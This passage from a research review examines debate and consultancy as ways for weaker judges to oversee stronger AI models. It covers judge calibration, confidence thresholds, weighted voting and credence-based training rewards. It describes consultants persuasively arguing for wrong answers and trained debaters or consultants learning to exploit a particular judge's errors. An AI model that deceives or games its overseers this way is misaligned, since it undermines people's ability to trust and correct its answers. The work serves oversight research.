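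A judge who says 90% after every convincing argument is overconfident by 21 points with the first kind of consultant but close to calibrated with the second. Some of the overconfidence in assigned consultancy may therefore come from judges treating the consultant like an ordinary adviser, which is another reason to tell them about the coin toss.

The figures in the right-hand column probably give the argument too much weight. An expert who is free to choose will be wrong mainly on hard questions, where the judge is also less likely to notice the error. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had chosen than against ones it had been assigned. In the extreme case, where judges accept right and wrong answers equally often, the argument carries no information and the credence should stay at 88%. The expert's record also varies with the task, and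 was 84% on tasks without a hidden article and 71% on questions with images.

Open consultancy's accuracy is not a good enough reason to replace assigned consultancy, because it depends mostly on how honest and capable current models are, and oversight is meant to detect when that changes. A user who accepted every answer from the consultant that was right 88% of the time, and reported 88% confidence each time, would get a log score of −0.53. That is better than the judges of human debates scored, even before the penalty for rounds. But this score would be a poor reason to abandon debate, since the same user would also accept every false answer.

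The expert in these open consultancies was also not a very demanding opponent. Recchia and colleagues point out that the original proposal trained the expert to be as convincing as possible. Neither their study nor Kenton and colleagues' included this training.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoided both fixed rates by estimating how often an expert would choose the truth from how much the protocol rewards it. In their formula, the chance of arguing for the right answer is eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the agent score difference divided by a constant, which they set to 1. A difference of 0.35, typical of their consultancies, gives 59%, and debate's 1.4 gives 80%. This is attractive because it doesn't assume that experts stay honest when the protocol rewards lying. The constant is arbitrary, though, and a smaller one would move both figures closer to 100%.

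For now, looking separately at what happens when the expert is wrong is the most informative approach. Elasky and colleagues did this with open consultancy. They avoided plain accuracy because it rewards a judge who agrees with everything. If 88% of the answers are correct, such a judge is 88% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.47, since it never identifies a wrong answer (own arithmetic). Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on the three pairings of models where it helped. Judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. The change on the other two pairings was between −0.2 and 1.4 points, which could be chance.

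Debate's advantage thus doesn't depend entirely on forcing consultants to lie, at least for model judges on programming and logic puzzles. No comparable study uses human judges or asks judges for probabilities. Consultancy with an assigned answer also still describes a situation people face. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. They usually don't know the model's record on questions like theirs, so they can't tell which column of the table applies to them.

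## How to use a judge's confidence

Besides comparing protocols, a user can act only on a judge's confident answers, give confident judges more weight when several disagree, or reward debaters for how far they shift the judge's probability. The first use is the least demanding, because the judge only has to be wrong less often when it is more confident. The other two can go badly wrong when a judge is overconfident.

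### Setting doubtful cases aside

Suppose a user keeps every judgment at or above some confidence threshold and refers the rest to someone better able to decide, such as a person who can read the story. *Coverage* is the share of judgments the user keeps, and *selective accuracy* is the share of kept judgments that are right. To plot one against the other, the experimenter starts with all the judgments, drops the least confident first, and records the accuracy of the rest at each step. If the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, accuracy rises as coverage falls. If the judge always gives 80%, the curve is a single point, because every threshold keeps either all the judgments or none.

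The best threshold depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, while a referral costs R and always produces the right answer. Keeping a judgment that has a chance p of being right costs (1 − p)E on average, so the user should keep it when

p > 1 − R/E

If an error carries a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 1, the user should keep judgments that are more than 90% likely to be right. If the person who takes the referrals is wrong 5% of the time, each referral has an expected loss of 1.5, and the threshold drops to 85%.

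The p in this formula is the share of judgments at a given stated confidence that are right, which may differ from the stated confidence itself. Here are 100 invented judgments by an overconfident judge, where each error counts as a loss of 10 and each referral as a loss of 1. The last column gives the total loss if the user keeps that row and every row above it, and refers the rest.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Total cost |
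|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 80 |
| 90% | 30 | 25 (83%) | 100 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 140 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 180 |

Keeping only the judgments at 99% confidence has the lowest cost. A user who trusted the stated confidence would also keep the ones at 90%, which raises the cost to 100, the same as referring every case without consulting the judge.

The choice of threshold should depend on the accuracy of the judgments nearest it, not the accuracy of everything kept. The top two rows together seem to meet the target, with 63 of 70 cases right (90%), but only because the judgments in the top row are very accurate. The judgments at 90% confidence are right only 83% of the time, so keeping one gives an average loss of 1.67, compared with 1 for referring it.

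### What thresholds have achieved

Khan and colleagues applied a 75% confidence threshold to people's judgments of finished transcripts. Accuracy rose from 88% on all questions to 94% on the 65% that were kept. Out of 100 questions, a user would have about 4 errors and 35 referrals, compared with 12 errors if they kept everything. The threshold is better than either keeping everything or referring everything if an error is between about 4 and 17 times as bad as a referral (own arithmetic).

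Thresholds left many more errors in the answers of the judges that Carro and colleagues recruited. Accuracy was 61.3% with no threshold and 74.0% with a threshold of 75. A threshold of 85 kept 27.6% of the judgments and raised accuracy only to 75.0%. By the same calculation, the threshold of 85 is worth using only if an error is between about 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a referral. A user who needs 90% accuracy could not get it from these judges at any of the published thresholds.

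In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, even a threshold of 95% raised accuracy only from 84% to 88%.

Small samples can make a threshold look safer than it is. To be 95% sure that judgments above the threshold are at least 90% accurate, an experimenter needs 29 of them without an error, or 46 with one error (own arithmetic, assuming independent judgments). An experimenter who picks the best of several thresholds should also test it on new cases, because some of its lead is probably luck.

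In the situations debate is meant for, there may be nobody who can settle the referred cases. A referral could then mean another round, a second judge or no answer at all, and its downside is whatever the user loses by waiting or not knowing. The referred questions will tend to be the harder ones, so 94% accuracy on the easier two thirds is little evidence of how accurate the judge would be on the rest.

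### Why the order is enough, and when it fails

A threshold can work even with a badly calibrated judge, because the curve depends only on the order of the judgments. If the invented judge above had said 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% instead of 99%, 90%, 75% and 60%, a threshold of 70% would keep the same 40 judgments, with the same two errors. Recalibrating with a single temperature doesn't change the curve either. But the user needs some cases with known answers to set the threshold.

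Ordering judgments by confidence can fail when several judges share one threshold. Suppose one judge gives confidences from 60% to 80% and another from 85% to 99%, and both are right more often when they are surer. A threshold of 85% drops all of the first judge's answers and keeps all of the second's, including guesses. Setting a separate threshold for each judge solves this if each has enough labelled cases.

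A model judge's confidence may not rank cases usefully. When Khan and colleagues applied thresholds to GPT-4-Turbo's token probabilities, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every level of coverage, as it had been with human judges. But accuracy in consultancy stayed low even when they kept only the most confident judgments. We would expect this if the model's confidence depended on how persuasive the consultant was. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that is most confident after the most persuasive arguments will be confident in many wrong answers.

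Carro and colleagues showed a case where a confidence threshold makes things worse. They gave some model judges a true general belief about the topic in their instructions and others a false one. Among judges with the true belief, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the experiment. Among judges with the false belief, this happened only 10% to 37% of the time. Those judges were most confident when their verdicts agreed with the belief they had been given, so raising the threshold would discard their right answers first.

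The researchers planted these beliefs, and a model's own mistaken beliefs may be weaker. Still, a user can't tell from the confidence alone whether a judge holds a mistaken belief. A confidence threshold that worked on topics the model knows well could fail on a topic where it has learned something false.

### Letting confident judges count for more

When several judges assess the same question, the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. A *confidence-weighted vote* instead adds up the probabilities that the judges gave to each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. Here two judges lean slightly towards A and a third is nearly certain of B:

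| Judge | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 45% |
| Second | 60% | 40% |
| Third | 5% | 95% |
| Total | 120 | 180 |

The majority picks A, but the weighted vote gives B. Choosing B seems sensible if the third judge noticed a decisive quote that the other two missed.

The winner can depend on the details of the rule. Some versions add up only each judge's confidence in the answer they picked. Here that gives A 55 + 60 = 115 points and B 95, so A wins. If confidence runs from 50% to 100%, one judge can never outvote two under that rule, because two judges have at least 100 points between them and one judge has at most 100. One judge can outvote two if the ratings start at 0, or if the experimenter squares the confidences before adding them. Squaring gives A 6,625 points and B 9,025 here, so B wins.

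Adding the probabilities is the same as averaging them, which puts B at 60%. If the judges were calibrated and had independent evidence, it would be right to multiply their odds instead. This would give B odds of (45/55) × (40/60) × (95/5), or about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Averaging is more cautious, because judges who read the same debate have mostly the same evidence, and multiplying counts it several times and gives a figure that is too extreme.

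### What people gained from voting

Khan and colleagues had four to eight human judgments per question under each protocol and compared four ways of combining them: a simple majority, the single most confident judge, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote weighted by squared confidence. All four raised accuracy under every protocol, and the weighted votes did best. In debate, accuracy rose from 88% for a single judge to between 95% and 98%.

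Most of that gain may come from having more judges rather than from the weights. If six judges were each right 88% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 98.6% of the time (our calculation). The test also had only 47 questions, so 95% and 98% differ by one or two questions.

Voting also improved consultancy's results, but it made the setup less like consultancy, in which a judge hears arguments for only one answer. The researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random for each judgment, so there is a 97% chance that six judgments on a question drew on arguments for both answers (own arithmetic).

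Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, from judges who had read the same debate. After the debate, confidence-weighted votes were right in 47 groups (65.3%) and plain majority votes in 45 (62.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. The accuracy of confidence-weighted votes rose from 45.8% before the debate, a statistically significant gain, but this compares the same groups before and after reading, so it mainly measures the effect of the debate. The accuracy of plain majority votes also rose, from 43.1%.

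Judges who discussed the question in groups after the debate became more confident but no more accurate. Their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An experimenter who wants to weight votes by confidence should therefore record it before any discussion.

Six judges cost six times as much as one, so it makes sense to combine voting with a confidence threshold. In the story debates, the user could accept the 65% of judgments that have at least 75% confidence and ask five more judges about the rest. That takes an average of 2.75 judgments per question instead of 6. But nobody rechecks the confident mistakes, so accuracy could not exceed about 96% even if the extra judges settled every doubtful case correctly (own arithmetic).

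### Shared mistakes and loud ones

Voting removes errors only if the judges make them on different questions. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach about 90% by majority if their errors were independent. If all three are wrong about the same 20% of questions, they stay at 80%, and the user sees a unanimous vote for every wrong answer. Voting lowers accuracy on a question where each judge independently has only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of seven 29%.

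Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same transcript raised accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points, but further votes added nothing. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Repeated runs can cancel out random errors in the judge's reasoning, but they can't supply the evidence that a dishonest consultant left out.

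The panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in the study by Carro and colleagues did not become significantly more accurate after debate under either voting rule, and larger panels weren't significantly better than smaller ones. Each panel mixed judges who had been given the true belief with judges who had been given the false one. The results for seven judges show what the weights did:

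| Panel | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges with the true belief, three with the false one | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| Three judges with the true belief, four with the false one | 20.7% | 42.9% |
| All panels | 56.3% | 62.1% |

Weighting votes by confidence let the minority win more often, which helped when the minority held the true belief and hurt when it held the false one. The weighted vote did better than the unweighted vote overall, but the panels were designed so that the minority held the true belief as often as the false one. The judges in a real panel of identical models would probably all lean the same way.

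Using different models could make the judges' mistakes less alike. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed five models and varied personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical judges. The researchers did not test voting with mixed panels, so we don't know whether confidence weights would help there. Forcing judges to agree looks like a bad idea, since it reduced the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%.

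A single overconfident judge can also make a weighted vote less accurate than a plain majority. Suppose two calibrated judges say 70% and are right 70% of the time, while a third always says 95% but is right only 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a plain majority is right 74% of the time. A weighted vote that adds up the probabilities the judges give each side always follows the third judge, even when both of the others disagree (155 points to 145). The panel is therefore right only 60% of the time, the same as the third judge alone.

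Lowering the third judge's 95% to 60% restores the majority's 74%. So calibration matters more for combining judges than for setting a threshold for one of them. A judge who overstates their confidence can rank their own cases perfectly and still outweigh better judges. When there are too few labelled cases to correct each judge separately, a simple majority vote seems safer.

### Paying debaters by the judge's credence

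Researchers who train models to debate can use the judge's reply as the reward. Under a win-or-lose rule, a debater gets 1 if the judge favours its answer and 0 otherwise. Michael and colleagues instead scored each human debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in the answer that debater defended. A third option is to use the credence itself.

| Judge's credence in the debater's answer | Win or lose | Credence | Logarithm |
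|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.10 | −3.32 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.45 | −1.15 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.55 | −0.86 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

The win-or-lose rule scores 45% as a loss and 55% as a win, and gives no credit for moving a judge from 10% to 45%. Both graded rules reward that improvement, so a debater can learn from debates it loses. The logarithmic rule gives larger rewards for gains at the low end. Moving a judge from 10% to 50% adds 2.32 to the reward, while moving one from 50% to 90% adds only 0.85.

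When the debaters are two copies of one model, this rule rewards them jointly for leaving the judge undecided. Their scores add up to −2 if the judge ends at 50%, but to −3.47 if the judge ends at 90% for one side. With the credence itself as the reward, the two scores always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense. The problem is less serious when the debaters are people who each want to win, as they were when Michael and colleagues used the rule to rank debaters on leaderboards, not to train models.

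Only judges lost points for extra rounds, because a debater who faced the same penalty and expected to lose would have saved points by losing quickly, perhaps by making a worse argument.

### What an overconfident judge does to the reward

An overconfident judge turns a graded reward into a nearly win-or-lose one. Suppose a debater writes two versions of a speech, and a calibrated judge would give the debater's answer a final probability of 60% after the first and 75% after the second. An overconfident judge might give 98% and 99%. The difference in reward shrinks from 0.15 to 0.01, which random variation in the judge's replies can easily hide.

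When the verdict changes, the opposite happens. If an undecided judge happened to give a speech 98% in one run and 2% in another, training would treat that random difference as decisive. The logarithm makes this worse for whoever loses, because an honest debater loses 6.64 bits when the judge gives the true answer a credence of 1%.

Partly for this reason, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on people's verdicts and confidence before using it to reward the debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. On each of its turns, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, averaged over all the endings that speech led to.

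The researchers then used a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely. The usual method records only which text is better. Theirs also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches scored C₁ and C₂, the training aimed for a preference for the first of

1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a preference of 80%, while 0.62 and 0.60 give only 53%. The usual method would treat both preferences as 100%. The overconfident judge's scores above, 0.99 and 0.98, give a preference of 52%, compared with 74% for the calibrated judge's 0.75 and 0.60.

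One experiment compared three rewards after one round of training: the judge's confidence, its logarithm and its log-odds. Models trained with the logarithm beat those trained by the usual method in 67% of debates, and models trained with the log-odds did so in 71%. Both lost to models trained with plain confidence, winning 41% and 42% of those debates. The log-odds may have done worse than plain confidence because they magnify differences near 0% and 100%, where small errors in the judge's confidence matter most. For example, they count a rise from 90% to 99% as slightly larger than one from 50% to 90%.

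This is evidence that the size of the judge's confidence helps, but it isn't a test against a pure win-or-lose reward, because the usual method also used the judge's confidence to decide which of the two speeches was better, even when both won. The comparison also measured how often debaters won, and a reward that makes debaters more persuasive doesn't necessarily make judgments more accurate.

The judge was right 4 percentage points more often with debaters who had received the full training than with the same model before this training, a highly significant difference. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

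Debaters trained against a judge can learn to exploit its errors as well as to argue better. One way to check for this is to show their arguments to a judge not used in training. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as this second judge. Its ranking of debaters from different stages of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's ranking. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

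### Rewards from plain verdicts

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues asked whether a weak judge can label a stronger model's answers accurately enough for the labels to serve as rewards. They trained no models and used only plain verdicts. The gain they found on three of five pairings came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. They consider accepting a wrong answer the more important error because rewarding it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

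Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Stopping after the opening statements would therefore save compute, which could be used to ask the judge several times and average its probabilities.

It is unclear whether those probabilities would make better rewards than the verdicts. With probabilities, a wrong answer that the judge narrowly accepted would get less reward than one it was sure about. But on the two pairings where debate failed, judges often summarised the critic's claims without checking them, so there is little reason to expect their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Selective accuracy on labelled answers is worth measuring first. If the judge's most confident labels are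 no more accurate than the rest, using its confidence as a reward adds only noise.
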